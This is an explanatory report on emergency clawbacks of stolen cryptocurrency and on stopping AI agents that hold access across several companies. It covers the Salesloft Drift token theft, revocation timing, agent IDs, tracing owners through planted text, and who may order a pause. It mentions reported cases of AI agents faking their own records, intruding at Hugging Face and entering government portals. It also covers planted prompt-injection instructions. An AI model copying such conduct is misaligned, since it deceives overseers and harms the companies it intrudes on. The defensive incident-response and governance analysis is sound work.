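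Delegates also wanted to see how the shortfall was calculated. The proposal put it at about 76,127 rsETH, but it listed 152,577 rsETH in claims and 40,373 in confirmed backing, a gap of 112,204. Aave Labs replied that no order of priority was needed because other contributions would close the gap completely. By April 30, a group called DeFi United had raised more than $300 million from Aave, Kelp's business partners and others.

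On May 1, lawyers for a second group of claimants, people with unpaid US court judgments against North Korea, served a restraining notice on Arbitrum's token holders as a body. According to DL News, their clients include relatives of a Christian minister whom North Korean agents abducted in 2000; the relatives won a $330 million judgment in 2015. Investigators had publicly attributed the Kelp theft to North Korean hackers, and the lawyers argued that if the ether was North Korean property, it could go towards the unpaid judgments.

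Aave argued that "a thief does not own what he steals" and called the North Korean attribution unproven, according to The Block's *Aave fights court-ordered $73 million ETH freeze* (2026). The principle is sound, since creditors can normally take only what the debtor owns. But the attackers stole rsETH and used it as collateral to borrow the ether. Courts often distinguish property taken outright from property that the owner was deceived into handing over, which the fraudster may own until the victim cancels the deal. The creditors' claim is therefore stronger than Aave's argument suggests, though it would still be odd for the people who had just lost the money to pay a debt that North Korea had owed for a decade.

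On May 8, Judge Margaret Garnett allowed token holders to vote on moving the ether to a company, Aave LLC, and ruled that voting would not violate the restraining notice. The restriction would follow the ether to Aave LLC. yyctrader's *Court Greenlights Arbitrum DAO Vote to Move $71M in Recovered Kelp ETH* notes that she did not decide whether the creditors could have the ether. Five days later she asked both sides for further argument, according to OneKey's *NY Judge Postpones Hearing on Aave’s Bid to Unlock $71M* (2026). The vote was due to close on May 28, and approval would only have changed who held the ether.

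The dispute also created legal risk for the delegates who vote. Aave Labs promised unlimited cover for legal claims against the council, the Arbitrum Foundation and Offchain Labs, which develops Arbitrum's software. Delegates got only indirect protection, through an insurance policy capped at $10 million in total. Several objected that they would carry a personal legal risk for a decision that benefited the company asking for it. A network that sends such decisions to a vote should give voters the same protection as its council, because cautious voters will otherwise stay away.

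Aave Labs and colleagues planned in their amended proposal to borrow money to replace the ether while the case continued, so victims did not have to wait for the court. They had already forced the sale of the attackers' collateral at Aave, with the approval of Aave's voters. When somebody can afford it, it is much better to pay victims first and argue over the recovered assets afterwards.

### The Binance assets on Arbitrum

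The council used its power again after the Binance theft, taking 8,426 ether and 74.6 million ARB, worth about $30 million together. It acted at 00:08 UTC on October 30, about four hours after the main transfers began, according to the Taiwanese outlet 品傳媒's *幣安提案Arbitrum DAO 取回遭凍結8,426枚ETH與ARB* (2026). It had already worked out the method in April, and the theft was beyond doubt.

ARB carries voting rights, so taking it from the thieves protected later votes as well as the money. A proposal of this kind needs at least 150 million ARB in favour or abstaining, and the thieves had half that amount. They could have used it to vote against any later attempt to take back their other assets.

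Binance asked for the assets on November 5. It offered the same kind of unlimited legal cover as Aave Labs had, and agreed to hold off if a court blocked the transfer. CoinLab's *Arbitrum DAO vote to give Binance 8,426 ETH, 74.6M ARB hits quorum* (2026) reports that holders of 160.6 million ARB had voted yes by December 2. That was enough for a valid vote, but only about 1.6% of the ten billion ARB in existence. Voting was due to close on December 4, and an approved transfer would have to wait at least another 18 days.

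The wait has a cost even for a victim as rich as Binance. The market value of the ether alone fell from about $19 million on November 2 to about $13 million a month later, and nobody could sell it in between. Selling frozen assets for dollars immediately would remove the risk of a falling price, but it would be a second irreversible decision, made before anyone had settled who owned them.

Meanwhile, Binance was pursuing the same assets in court. On December 1, an Abu Dhabi judge approved a six-week deadline for handing over assets from the theft, according to Basis Desk's *ADGM Sets 6-Week Asset Handover in $6.3B Binance Hack* (2026). Binance was seeking orders against 11 defendants and had reached, or was close to reaching, agreements with five more, including an agreement in principle with the Arbitrum Foundation. Binance must keep any assets it receives separate from its own money until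 the court decides who owns them.

A court order can conflict with a vote, because the foundation can promise to cooperate but can't make token holders vote yes. If they refused, a judge might instead order the council members to move the assets, since they are publicly known and able to do so. Travers Smith expects that courts may issue orders to people who take part in a network's governance. In a similar case, after the theft of $320 million from the Wormhole bridge in 2022, an English court ordered the company behind the Oasis application to use a known flaw in its own contracts to take back stolen assets.

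The Oasis order has a clear advantage over a council's decision, because a judge considered the claim before anyone moved the money. It also shows that people who can carry out a clawback may not be free to refuse one.

### Innocent buyers

A clawback is simplest while the thief still has the assets. The transfers on Sui, Gnosis Chain and Arbitrum all took assets from the attackers' own addresses. Suppose instead that the thief sells ten ether to an innocent trader for a fair price. Taking the ether back would repay the victim but shift the loss to the trader, who would have no realistic hope of recovering the purchase price from the thief.

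The law does not always favour the original owner. A buyer of a stolen bicycle generally has to give it back, whereas a shop that accepts a stolen banknote in good faith can keep it. Many US states have adopted rules that treat digital assets more like the banknote, so someone who buys them in good faith and without notice of another person's claim can keep them. A clawback by validators or a council could therefore take property from its legal owner.

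The legal notices that Binance sent to wallets also make it harder for anyone who now buys from those wallets to claim they bought "without notice", since the notices are on the public ledger. The notices don't prove that the current holders knew anything when they bought. Some holders may never see a zero-value transaction from an unfamiliar address, or may take it for spam.

Travers Smith warns that an innocent person who loses assets because of a tracing error may have a claim against whoever received them, and perhaps against the people who ordered the transfer. A prudent rule would allow clawbacks without a court order only for assets the thief still holds. Assets that have passed to a buyer could stay frozen for a short time while a court hears from the buyer and the theft victim.

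### Precedent, and victims nobody rescues

Opponents of a clawback usually worry most that it will lead to others. On Gnosis Chain's forum, a user called TheVoidFreak asked what would prevent more frequent changes to the ledger once it was no longer immutable. Elem and Talmon draw a parallel with states of emergency, which governments can keep renewing long after the original crisis. Israel's state of emergency, for example, has been in force since 1948.

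Ethereum's history supports this worry less than one might expect. In November 2017, somebody destroyed a contract that many Parity wallets depended on, and about 514,000 ether became permanently stuck. Restoring the ether would have taken nothing from anyone, since it still belonged to the wallets' owners. A proposal to restore it lost a poll the following April, with about 55% against, and Ethereum never adopted the proposal, even though the network had reversed an earlier disaster.

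Arbitrum's council, by contrast, used the power twice in just over six months, and took hours the second time instead of days. The difference may be in how hard each decision is to carry out. Another fork of Ethereum would need thousands of operators to install new software and might split the network again, whereas Arbitrum's council needs nine signatures. Precedent is therefore a bigger worry where a small group can easily repeat the act, and published criteria would do the most good there.

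The stuck Parity ether was worth about $150 million at the time, more than twice what the attacker took from The DAO. But it was only about 0.5% of all ether, compared with about 14% for The DAO's holdings. A rescue evidently depends on how many people in the network share the loss, as well as on the strength of the victims' claim.

Someone who loses $3,000 on Arbitrum has much the same moral claim as Binance, but can't realistically expect the help of nine council members, a team of developers and a seven-week vote. The courts are not much of a substitute either. In *Timoria v. Anis* (Holland & Knight, 2025), employees of a company in Curaçao took its ether. The company transferred its ownership rights to a subsidiary in Delaware, which sued there. The judge did not accept that this gave the court jurisdiction over whoever held the coins.

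A large rescue isn't wrong just because small victims get no help. But all users bear the ongoing burden of the council's power, including the risk that somebody misuses it, while only victims of very large thefts can expect to benefit. Publishing a minimum amount for rescues would at least be honest, and small victims would know to go straight to the police and the exchanges.

A network could also do more for small victims. Adding an address to a validators' blocklist takes little work, and most of the effort goes into checking the claim. A network could accept small claims that come with a police case number, freeze the addresses for a few days, and vote once every few months on all uncontested transfers together. Large victims could pay for the checking, much as Binance and Aave Labs already offer to pay the council's legal costs.

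The main obstacle may be legal. In *Tulip Trading*, a company that said it had lost access to its bitcoin argued that the developers of Bitcoin's software owed it a duty to help. In 2023, England's Court of Appeal found the argument serious enough for a trial, and the question was how much control the developers really had. Arbitrum's council has shown that it has control. If a court held that anyone able to return stolen assets must do so on request, many networks would probably give up that power.

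## Stopping an AI agent that works across several companies' systems

No single group can cut off an AI agent whose access comes from several unrelated companies. By contrast, nine members of Arbitrum's Security Council can take ether from a thief on their own network. The companies that give an agent access have to act together to stop it, and some steps work much better in the right order.

### What each party can stop

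The deployer, such as the furniture maker, is the organisation that runs the agent for its own purposes. Five other kinds of company can also cut off something the agent needs. The speeds below are rough estimates for a company that has someone on duty and already knows which agent to stop.

| Party | What it can stop | How fast | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deployer | The agent's program, its scheduled tasks and its accounts | Minutes, if it has a list and can still log in | Actions that other companies have already accepted |
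| Model provider | The agent's use of the model | Minutes | Stolen logins that work without a model; agents that switch to another model |
| Cloud host | The machine and its network connections | Minutes | Copies of the agent or its credentials elsewhere |
| Credential issuer | New tokens at once; existing ones when services check for revocation | Seconds, or until the tokens expire | Credentials from other issuers |
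| Tool or data provider | Access to its own service | Minutes | Data the agent has already copied |
| Bank or token issuer | Pending payments, or tokens at a known address | Minutes to an hour | Completed payments, shipped goods and coins without an issuer |

How much the model provider can do depends on who runs the agent's software. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) distinguishes agents that a company runs on its own infrastructure from agents that a provider runs for it. If the company runs the agent, the provider sees only requests to the model, and refusing them does not remove the agent's credentials. If the provider runs it, the provider may also store the credentials, so a single call could stop the program and close its connections. The deployer should know which kind of agent it has before an emergency.

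Suppose five operators each have a 90% chance of acting within an hour, independently of one another. The chance that all five do so is only 59% (0.9⁵). The chance that exactly one is late is 33%, and one late operator was enough to keep the theft going at the furniture maker. For a 90% chance that all five act in time, each would have to be about 98% reliable.

A second round of calls is probably easier to arrange. If an operator that misses the first hour has a 90% chance of acting in the second, all five will have acted within two hours about 95% of the time. In practice, though, the operators' delays are not independent. A public holiday slows all of them, and if they all wait for a call from the furniture maker that deployed the agent, one sleeping employee there delays them all.

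### The Salesloft Drift thefts

In August 2025, an intruder used an AI chat agent's credentials to copy data from hundreds of companies. The agent, Salesloft's Drift, is a chatbot that companies put on their websites to talk to potential buyers. Many companies had connected Drift to Salesforce, where they kept customer records and support tickets, and Drift held an OAuth token for each connection. The intruder stole the tokens and used them without going through the chatbot.

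*Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025), written for Google, was the first detailed account. The other dates come from Salesloft's *Trust Center*, Salesforce's *Security Advisory* (2025) and Cloudflare (2025), an internet infrastructure company and one of the victims.

| Date in 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| March–June | The intruder enters the account where Salesloft keeps its code, and later takes tokens from Drift's cloud systems |
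| August 8–18 | The intruder copies data from customers' Salesforce accounts |
| August 20 | Salesloft and Salesforce revoke Drift's Salesforce tokens |
| August 23 | Cloudflare learns that it is a victim |
| August 28, 04:09 UTC | Salesforce disconnects Drift |
| August 28, later | Salesforce disconnects Salesloft's other products; Google warns that every token stored in Drift may be compromised |
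| September 5 | Salesloft takes Drift offline |
| September 7 | Salesforce reconnects the other products, but not Drift |
| September 16 | Drift comes back online |

The revocation came two days after the last known theft from Salesforce. It cancelled the existing tokens, but Salesloft then asked customers to log in again, which gave Drift new ones. The intruder may still have been inside Drift at that point, since Mandiant, the security firm that investigated for Salesloft, dates the intrusion from March 22 to September 5. Salesloft saw no sign of continuing malicious activity, but nobody had yet declared Drift clean, and customers could give it new tokens for eight days until Salesforce disconnected it.

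The first revocation also missed the Drift tokens that the intruder had used on August 9 to read email in a few Google accounts. Google revoked those tokens only after its investigation confirmed on August 28 that the intruder had used them.

Salesloft could cancel OAuth tokens centrally, but some customers had connected Drift to other services with fixed keys. Salesloft asked those customers to revoke each key in the other service and create a new one. Drift's settings page listed the connections, so a customer who hadn't copied the list before September 5 presumably had to reconstruct it.

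Customers also had to search their logs for the intruder's addresses and the stolen records for passwords and keys. In the stolen support tickets, Cloudflare found 104 of its access tokens that might have let the intruder into its customers' accounts. It replaced all of them and saw no suspicious use. It notified the affected customers on September 2, 16 days after the intruder copied the tickets. Cloudflare had lost three of those days because nobody told it until August 23 that the August 20 revocation involved its data.

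A similar theft followed in June 2026. According to the *Cybersecurity Alert* from FINRA, which oversees US brokers, an intruder broke into the software company Klue and stole customers' tokens for Salesforce, Slack, Zoom, Google Drive and several other services. Klue detected the breach on June 12, and Salesforce's *Security Advisory* (2026) announced on June 17 that Salesforce had disconnected Klue's app. Measured from discovery to disconnection, this five-day response was faster than the one in 2025, but still far too slow to protect data that a program can copy in minutes.

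### The response in order

An operator that can suspend a suspicious agent in its own system should do so before starting the wider response. The remaining work goes roughly in this order, with several people working in parallel if possible.

1. Identify the agent and its owner. The operator looks up the account or token behind the activity and calls the deployer, mainly to learn where else the agent has access.

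2. Preserve the logs. Responders copy the agent's memory and pending tasks, along with the records that SAFE's draft lists, to storage that the agent can't reach. They do this before switching off the machine, which can erase whatever it holds in working memory. Responders should suspend accounts instead of deleting them, because deletion may take the records too.

3. Revoke the credentials, starting with those that can move money or create other credentials. OpenAI advises responders to revoke the narrowest affected authority and then verify that downstream work has stopped. That makes sense when they know what the intruder took. The furniture maker, whose agent sent out all five sets, should cancel all five.

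4. Block new sessions. The agent may restart on a schedule or ask for a new token, as Drift could after August 20. Responders have to disable the login itself and any automatic restart.

5. Deal with actions already under way. Ending the agent's program may leave a valid token with another service, and revoking a token doesn't stop a job that has already started. Somebody has to list the queued payments, open orders and scheduled messages, and ask each recipient to hold them. The furniture maker's second supplier could still have kept the timber in its warehouse if anyone had called before the lorry left.

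6. Find agents that it created or influenced. An agent may have divided its work among sub-agents with credentials of their own. It may also have left instructions in a shared document or in another agent's memory. Meghnagi and colleagues recommend asking what the agent could have reached, as well as what the attacker did, and checking which other systems trusted its output.

7. Undo what can be undone, one action at a time.

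8. Restart with new credentials and narrower permissions. The new purchasing agent might be able to prepare payments but not send them, and might order only to existing addresses.

Undoing the agent's actions is likely to take longest. SiliconANGLE's *Beyond shared responsibility* (2026) gives the example of an agent that changes a customer record, alters what the customer is entitled to, triggers a payment, opens a service ticket and writes to the customer. Some of these actions may be right and others wrong. Restoring a backup would erase the correct changes along with the wrong ones, and wouldn't recall the payment or the letter. People who know the business have to decide which actions to keep, so the security team alone can't declare the work finished.

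Better tools for reversing an agent's actions would help, but they could also give developers and users less reason to prevent mistakes. Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025) point this out in *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, and note that whoever runs the reversal service bears the cost. They suggest charging users a premium or making them pay part of each claim, as insurers do.

Before the restart, responders need to test repeatedly whether the original attack still works, because the same malicious text may succeed in one session and fail in the next, as Meghnagi and colleagues note. If planted instructions still work one time in ten, 20 tests will miss the problem 12% of the time. Getting that below 1% takes about 45 tests. The tests should also cover the agent's ordinary work, since a repair can break something unrelated.

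### Identifying an agent and its owner

The bank and the supplier could have connected their alarms if both had seen the same name for the agent. An OAuth token doesn't provide one, because it identifies the agent only to the service that accepts it. Chan and colleagues propose giving every agent instance an ID that it would present everywhere. An instance is one running copy of an agent, with its own user, tools and history. The ID could also link sub-agents to the agent that created them, so that responders who stop that agent know which sub-agents to look for.

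Another proposal is identity binding, which means verifying a person or company and linking that identity to the agent. It works much like a car's number plate, which other drivers can read but only certain authorities can trace to the owner. For emergencies, the register should also hold the phone number of somebody who can stop the agent at night, because a company's legal name is of little use to a bank clerk who spots a problem at 9 p.m. on a Friday.

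IDs have weaknesses. An outsider who has copied a supplier login can use it without presenting any ID. An agent could also present someone else's ID, so the scheme needs cryptographic proof that the ID is genuine. Chan and colleagues add that attackers could use leaked IDs to find valuable agents and learn which services they visit. An ID helps only when the companies that see it recognise it, so early adopters will get little benefit.

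*Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel et al., 2026) presents a way to trace the owner of an agent with no ID through the model provider. An authorised body, such as the police or a platform's abuse team, places unusual text where the agent will read it. This might be an invented reference code in a reply to a customer. The agent passes the text to its model, so the text appears in the provider's logs. The authorised body then gives the provider the text and a narrow time window, and the provider searches for the account that submitted it.

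In tests on real agents, the method was nearly perfect when the deployer wasn't trying to hide. A deployer who is can rewrite incoming text to remove odd codes. For those cases, the method uses features that the agent needs for its task, such as a particular combination of topic and tone in a phone call, so removing them also makes the agent worse at its job.

The method works only if a provider hosts the model and logs its use, so it can't trace an agent whose owner runs the model privately. Investigators still have to guess which providers to ask. The agent must also keep running until it reads the planted text, which delays stopping it. If the agent has already read something distinctive, such as an internal server name, the provider could search the logs for that instead, and the victim could cut the agent off at once.

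### How long a token outlasts a stop order

Many services validate a token by checking the issuer's signature and the expiry time, without contacting the issuer. This is fast, and it works even when the issuer is offline. But a service that checks tokens this way keeps accepting a revoked token until it expires. A token valid for an hour can therefore work for up to an hour after a stop order. If responders took 30 minutes to give the order, the agent could still be working 90 minutes after the first alert.

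The service can check every request with the issuer, which ends access almost immediately but delays each one and makes the service depend on the issuer. The issuer can also shorten the token's lifetime. With five-minute tokens, the same agent would lose access within 35 minutes of the alert. But it would have to renew its token 12 times as often, and an outage at the issuer would stop every agent within five minutes.

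Agents often also have a longer-lived refresh token, which they exchange for new access tokens. Revoking only the refresh token leaves the current access token working until it expires, while revoking only the access token lets the agent get another. Salesloft and Salesforce revoked both kinds on August 20.

OpenAI recommends issuing the agent a token for each task, which it exchanges at each service for narrow, short-lived credentials. With this setup, an outsider who hijacked the furniture maker's agent while it was comparing timber prices would not have found a bank credential.

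Short token lifetimes can't stop a theft that finishes before the token expires. The program that copied Cloudflare's support tickets ran for three minutes and 22 seconds, less than the lifetime of a five-minute token. A limit on how many records a connected app can export per hour would probably have protected more of the tickets.

### Sending a revocation to other companies

The best existing tool for telling other companies about a revocation is the Shared Signals Framework, a standard that the OpenID Foundation approved in final form in September 2025. Before then, a service that relied on another company to log its users in had no standard way to receive security updates after the login, even though sessions can last for weeks (OpenID Foundation, 2025).

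The framework calls the company that sends updates a transmitter and the one that gets them a receiver. Suppose the furniture maker's agent logs in to a supplier through an outside login provider. Stopping it would work like this:

1. Well before any emergency, the supplier's system asks the login provider for a stream of updates and specifies which kinds it wants.
2. On Friday evening, the furniture maker tells the login provider to end the agent's sessions.
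3. The login provider writes a short message that identifies the agent, says that its session is revoked and gives the time. It signs the message with its private key.
4. It sends the message to the supplier, or holds it until the supplier's system next asks for updates.
5. The supplier's system checks the signature against the login provider's published key, finds the matching session and ends it.

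*OpenID Continuous Access Evaluation Profile 1.0* (Cappalli and Tulshibagwale, 2025) defines the messages, which can concern "human or robotic users". One message can end every session that matches a description, such as all of one user's sessions on one customer's account. Another message is for a change in risk level. The furniture maker's login provider could send it when it suspects a problem but isn't sure, and the supplier might then hold large orders for approval.

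The message only provides information, so the receiver decides what to do. If the supplier's system ignores the message, the agent keeps its access. If the system checks for updates only every ten minutes, the agent keeps its access until the next check. The two companies also have to set up the stream beforehand. The furniture maker's bank and second supplier have no reason to have set one up, and the standard doesn't give them a way to find each other.

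Another gap is that the standard's list of credential types includes passwords, PINs and certificates but not the fixed keys that many agents rely on. Two companies can agree to add another type, but each pair that wants this has to make its own agreement.

A stream would have been of limited help to Drift's customers. Cloudflare could have learned of the revocation on August 20 instead of August 23 and started replacing the 104 tokens three days sooner, but its tickets had already been stolen. To prevent the theft, somebody would have had to notice the intruder first. One message to Salesforce could then have protected hundreds of companies. Apple, IBM and Okta, which provides login services, are among the companies that have adopted the standards.

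### Stop requests and records that an intruder can't forge

Someone who can forge a stop request can shut down a competitor's agents, so operators need to verify who sent each request. The framework's signed messages already have most of the necessary fields. They name the sender and the intended recipient, so nobody can reuse a message meant for the bank on a supplier. Each message also has a unique number, which lets the recipient detect a repeated message. According to a presentation at FOSDEM, a software conference, the signature also prevents the sender from later denying that they sent the message.

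Companies without a stream between them could send stop requests in the same format. Each request would also need the agent's ID, the action to stop and the time the request expires. A supplier could then suspend orders from the furniture maker's agent until 9 a.m. without closing the whole account.

A valid signature proves only that somebody used the right key. An intruder inside the furniture maker's systems may have that key and could send a message cancelling the stop. Operators should act on a signed request to stop, but confirm by phone before acting on any request to resume. Stopping a purchasing agent for an hour by mistake usually does little harm, but restarting it by mistake could empty the account.

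Records need similar protection, since agents in the July incident had faked some of theirs. A common method is to include a hash of the previous entry in each log entry. Changing an old entry changes its hash, which then no longer matches the one stored in the next entry, so the forger has to rewrite everything after it. If the company sends the latest hash to an outside party every few minutes, the forger would have to change that party's copy too. Hashing protects entries only after they are written, so a separate system should write the log to prevent the agent from recording something false from the start.

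### Where the cryptocurrency comparison fails

An issuer can freeze stablecoins because they exist only as balances in its contract. A model's weights are a file, and anyone with a copy can run it on a suitable computer without the developer's permission. The developer can't freeze the copy. It can ask cloud hosts to shut down machines that run it, if it can find them, but a thief can use private machines. Even stolen bitcoin is easier to deal with, because only one address can hold a coin at a time. A thief can make a hundred copies of a model, and recovering 99 of them achieves almost nothing because the thief can still run and copy the last one.

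Disclosed data is also hard to take back. Cloudflare could make 104 stolen tokens worthless by replacing them, but it couldn't replace its customers' names and phone numbers or the contents of their support tickets. Responders to a crypto theft can reasonably hope to recover some of the money weeks later, whereas most of the protection against data theft comes from limiting what the agent can read before an incident.

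Stopping an agent abruptly can also do more harm than halting a blockchain. A blockchain transaction either happens completely or not at all, so a halt doesn't leave any half finished. But an agent's task may involve several systems that update independently. Suppose a hospital's agent is changing a patient's medicine, and responders stop it after it has cancelled the old prescription but before it has entered the new one. The patient then has neither prescription, and the ward staff may not know.

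The hospital should decide in advance how the agent stops. The agent could refuse new tasks immediately, finish or reverse any step that would be dangerous to leave half done, and give the staff a list of all unfinished tasks. A compromised agent can't be trusted to do this, so a separate program has to keep the list in a form the staff can use without the agent. Responders would still stop the agent immediately if it were actively causing harm.

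A broad stop can disrupt even ordinary business. Salesforce disconnected Salesloft's main sales product for ten days along with Drift, although Salesloft's *Salesforce Integrations* (2025) reported no evidence of malicious activity in the main product's connections. Customers could still make calls and send emails, but their records stopped updating between Salesloft and Salesforce, and they couldn't use their sales forecasts. Salesforce's caution was understandable, since Mandiant hadn't yet confirmed that the intruder had stayed out of the main product. A clearer separation between Drift and the main product might have shortened the interruption.

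### Testing the plan together

Most current advice on exercises is for single companies. OpenAI recommends drills that include a compromised tool and an attempt to send out sensitive data. Meghnagi and colleagues suggest at least one tabletop exercise, in which staff talk through an imaginary incident. After the Hugging Face intrusion, the lawyer Bloch, in *AI models broke out and attacked a third party*, advised boards to ask whether their companies had simulated autonomous AI attacks. Exercises like these, run inside one company, would not reveal that the bank has an old phone number for the furniture maker.

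A joint exercise for the furniture maker would include its model provider, cloud host, bank and both suppliers. They would create a test agent with working credentials for dummy accounts, so nobody could ship real timber or move real money. The organisers would agree on a two-week window but not announce the day, and start outside office hours. They would give the bank a suspicious payment and one supplier an odd delivery address, and tell the others nothing.

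During the exercise, a script would try each of the agent's credentials every minute and record when it last worked, because a company may report that it has revoked a token while another service still accepts it. Suppose four credentials stop working after 8, 12, 25 and 40 minutes, and the fifth after three hours. The containment time is three hours, even though the median is 25 minutes. The companies also know which connection to fix.

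The organisers should add some complications:

- The furniture maker's email is unavailable because the intruder can read it.
- One supplier's usual contact doesn't answer.
- Somebody sends a forged stop request, which the operators should refuse.
- The agent has created a sub-agent with its own login.
- A genuine order is half finished when the stop arrives.

The exercise should continue through the restart, since a plan that ends with everything switched off is incomplete. The companies would issue new credentials, confirm that the old ones are still rejected, and decide what to do with the orders placed during the test.

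Quarterly exercises are weak evidence of reliability. An operator that responds in time only 70% of the time would still pass all four exercises in a year 24% of the time, and five such operators would all act within the hour only 17% of the time. Short monthly tests of the contact numbers would take little effort and would expose a weak operator sooner, because an operator that answers 70% of the time has only about a 1% chance of passing 12 in a row.

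Companies can also test their revocation streams automatically. A technical profile from the OpenID Foundation (2026) requires transmitters to send a test message whenever an authorised receiver requests one. The supplier's system could request one every night and alert somebody if it doesn't arrive. This tests the connection but not whether the supplier would end a session. To test that, the companies need to revoke a test agent's access from time to time and check whether it can get back in.

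## Deciding who may order a pause

Suppose one of the furniture maker's suppliers asks the bank, the cloud host and the model provider to stop the purchasing agent. The supplier may have noticed a theft, or it may want to keep the agent from finding cheaper timber elsewhere. All three companies can act within minutes, but they need to know whether the supplier has any right to ask.

Pause authority is the recognised right to order a freeze, pause, halt or revocation. People often discuss it as a single power, but for an agent that works across several companies it is really three:

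- A local cut-off suspends the agent in one operator's own system.
- A wider stop makes other operators suspend it too.
- An extension keeps the wider stop in force after the first emergency has passed.

A local cut-off needs the least justification. The bank can already refuse a payment that looks wrong, and a mistake mostly harms one customer, who knows whom to call. A wider stop interrupts business between companies that have seen nothing wrong, so it needs evidence that the agent is dangerous outside the system where the alarm began. The bank's right to block its own customer doesn't give it the right to stop that customer's dealings with everyone else. An extension needs a proper hearing, because by then there is time for one and the original reason for the stop may no longer hold.

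### Six possible holders

The speeds below assume that somebody is on duty.

| Holder | Speed | Information | Conflict of interest | Risk of abuse | Accountability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deployer | Minutes | Best on the agent's tasks and access | High; it loses the agent's work and may have to admit fault | Low; the usual failure is not acting | Customers and courts, after the harm |
| Affected party | Minutes, in its own system | Sees the harm, but only its own part | Varies; it may compete with the deployer | Moderate | Its contract with the deployer |
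| Model provider or cloud host | Minutes | Sees many customers, but not always what an agent is for | High if its own model is at fault | High, because many companies depend on it | Terms of service that it wrote |
| Standing council | An hour or more | Combines several companies' records | Depends on the members | Moderate | Good if it publishes reasons |
| Government body | Hours to months | Often poor at first | Political | High | Courts and legislatures, often slowly |
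| Automatic trigger | Seconds | Only what its rule measures | None, though the rule's author may have one | Attackers can set it off | None, unless a person answers for the rule |

A deployer needs nobody's permission to stop its own agent and should always have that power, but others should have it too. According to ABC News' *A timeline of developments in AI safety* (2026), OpenAI paused training of its most advanced models a day after disclosing that its agents had interacted with US government websites in unexpected ways. But a company that stops its agent may have to explain why, which gives it a reason to wait. Google didn't disclose that its Gemini model had hacked three companies in May until The Wall Street Journal asked about it. Australia's prime minister complained that OpenAI took too long to reveal that one of its agents had entered a government health-statistics portal in June.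 A late disclosure doesn't prove that the company was late to stop the agent, but other operators can't protect themselves from an agent they haven't heard of.

An affected party has a strong claim to act because the harm is happening to its own systems and customers. But it may understand very little of what it sees. A bank looking at a strange payment can't tell whether an intruder has taken over the agent or the furniture maker has found a new supplier. Some affected parties, like the supplier that keeps losing orders, would also benefit from stopping an agent that works perfectly. Affected parties should therefore have an unconditional right to cut the agent off from their own systems, but no right to order a wider stop.

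A model provider can stop an agent wherever it runs on the provider's model, and may recognise the same attack in several customers' logs. That reach is also the best reason not to rely on the provider alone, because a provider that sells its own purchasing software could suspend a competitor's agent and claim it was a precaution. The provider's own models may also carry out the attack, as they did in the July intrusion at Hugging Face.

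A council of several organisations can compare the bank's payment record with the supplier's delivery address, which neither company could do alone. The main concern is that the companies that can afford to staff a council overnight are likely to be the ones whose agents it would have to stop, and they may be lenient with each other.

The number of votes required for a pause matters too, and three out of five looks like a sensible compromise between reaching enough members at night and resisting forged requests. Suppose each of five council members has an 80% chance of answering at night. At least three will answer 94% of the time, but all five only 33% of the time. Suppose also that a forged request would fool each member 10% of the time. If all five examined it independently, it would get at least three votes about 0.9% of the time and at least two about 8% of the time. The actual risk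 is higher because they would all look at the same forged evidence.

Governments can compel a company that refuses to pause, and the company can challenge them in court. But governments can also use a safety power to win an unrelated dispute. In March 2026, the US Defense Department labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk". *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that the company had refused to let the Pentagon use its models for surveillance or autonomous warfare. An email in *Anthropic vs DoW 6 The Court Rules* shows that hours before the announcement, Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, told Anthropic they were "very close" to a deal. On March 26, a federal judge granted Anthropic a preliminary injunction against a government-wide ban, according to AI Law Wiki's *News March 26 2026* (2026). The department may have had reasons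 that the email doesn't reveal, but officials who are negotiating a contract with a company shouldn't also decide whether it is a danger.

An automatic trigger works at any hour and treats every operator's agents alike. But because compromised agents are rare, most of the agents it stops may not be compromised. If one of 100,000 agents working on a given day is compromised, a trigger that catches 99% of compromised agents and wrongly stops 0.1% of the others would very probably stop the compromised agent, along with about 100 others. This is tolerable if the trigger only holds a payment until a person has checked it, but it would be very disruptive if the trigger cancelled all of the agents' credentials.

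### Limits on emergency powers

Constitutional lawyers have long argued about how to let a government act quickly in a crisis without letting it keep the extra power. Elem and Talmon draw on this work and cite Poland's constitutional framework, which includes four principles that also suit AI agents.

- Legality means that a power must exist in written rules before anyone uses it. For agents, the natural place is the contract that each operator signs.
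- Last resort means that ordinary measures aren't enough. A supplier should normally hold a strange order and ring the furniture maker before asking for a wider stop.
- Proportionality means doing no more than the threat requires, such as blocking payments to new recipients while the agent carries on tracking deliveries.
- Limited purpose means that responders may use the power only to end the threat and restore normal business. They may not use it to collect an unpaid bill.

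The last-resort condition is the hardest of these to apply quickly, because a victim may not have time to prove that nothing else would work. A reasonable test is whether the deployer has failed to answer or the losses are still growing.

US practice in 2026 fell short on legality. In ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), a group of AI policy advocates asked President Trump to publish the government's framework for reviewing advanced AI systems. Companies had agreed to take part voluntarily, but outsiders couldn't read the terms. Keeping the framework confidential may protect security details, but it also prevents outsiders from checking whether officials are following it.

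Elem and Talmon also ask who declares an emergency. A published threshold is predictable and leaves less room for favouritism, but an attacker can stay below it. If a council acts only on losses above $100,000, a thief can take $90,000 from each of ten companies. People using their own judgement are better at catching such attacks, provided that they have to explain their decisions.

The last danger is that a temporary power becomes permanent. An expiry date doesn't prevent this if renewal is easy. Each declaration in Israel's long-running state of emergency lasts at most a year, but parliament can renew it indefinitely by a simple majority.

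### Ackerman's escalator

*The Emergency Constitution* (Ackerman, 2004) proposed letting a government act forcefully for a short time, then making each renewal of its emergency powers harder than the last. Ackerman was writing after the September 11 attacks and expected each new attack to produce repressive laws that outlived the panic.

Ackerman started with the Roman Republic, whose two chief executives, the consuls, could appoint a dictator in a crisis. A consul could not appoint himself, so he had little reason to exaggerate the danger. The dictator served for at most six months, and nobody could renew the term. Rome appointed about 90 dictators in 300 years, and none of them broke this rule. Ackerman thought it impractical to replace a modern president or prime minister during a crisis, so he looked for another way to achieve the same restraint.

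He called the result a "supermajoritarian escalator". The executive can act alone only until the legislature has had time to meet and consider the emergency. The emergency then ends unless legislators vote to continue it, by a larger majority each time. The table gives his schedule and a version for an AI agent, in which a council orders a wider stop and a separate panel of nine people votes on extensions.

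| Stage | State of emergency | Wider stop of an AI agent |
|---|---|---|
| Start | Executive alone, for one week, or two if the legislature isn't in session | Council alone, for 24 hours |
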